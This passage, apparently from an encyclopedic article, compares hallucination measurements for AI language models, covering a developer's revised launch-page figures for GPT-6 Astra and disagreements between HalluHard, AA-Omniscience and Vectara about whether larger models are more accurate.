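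Developers' own figures are another source of disagreement. GPT-6 Astra had the highest Omniscience Index in September 2026, at 44, just ahead of Fable 5.1. OpenAI's launch page gave a separate hallucination rate for Astra, which Fortune (2026) found had changed on the day of publication. Archived drafts of the page gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while a later version gave 2% and 9.4%. This lowered Astra's rate from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its best estimate of the available model's performance. Neither pair of numbers can be compared with rates from HalluHard or AA-Omniscience, which use different questions and counting methods.

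The methods also disagree about whether larger models are more accurate. On HalluHard, average hallucination rates fall with size within a family, from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for GPT-5 without reasoning. Claude's three sizes follow the same pattern, from 79.5% for Haiku 4.5 to 60.0% for Opus 4.5. On Vectara's summary test, however, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did much better than Gemini 3 Pro. Vectara's prompt forbids outside knowledge, while on HalluHard without web search, a model needs outside knowledge to name a real paper and describe it correctly.
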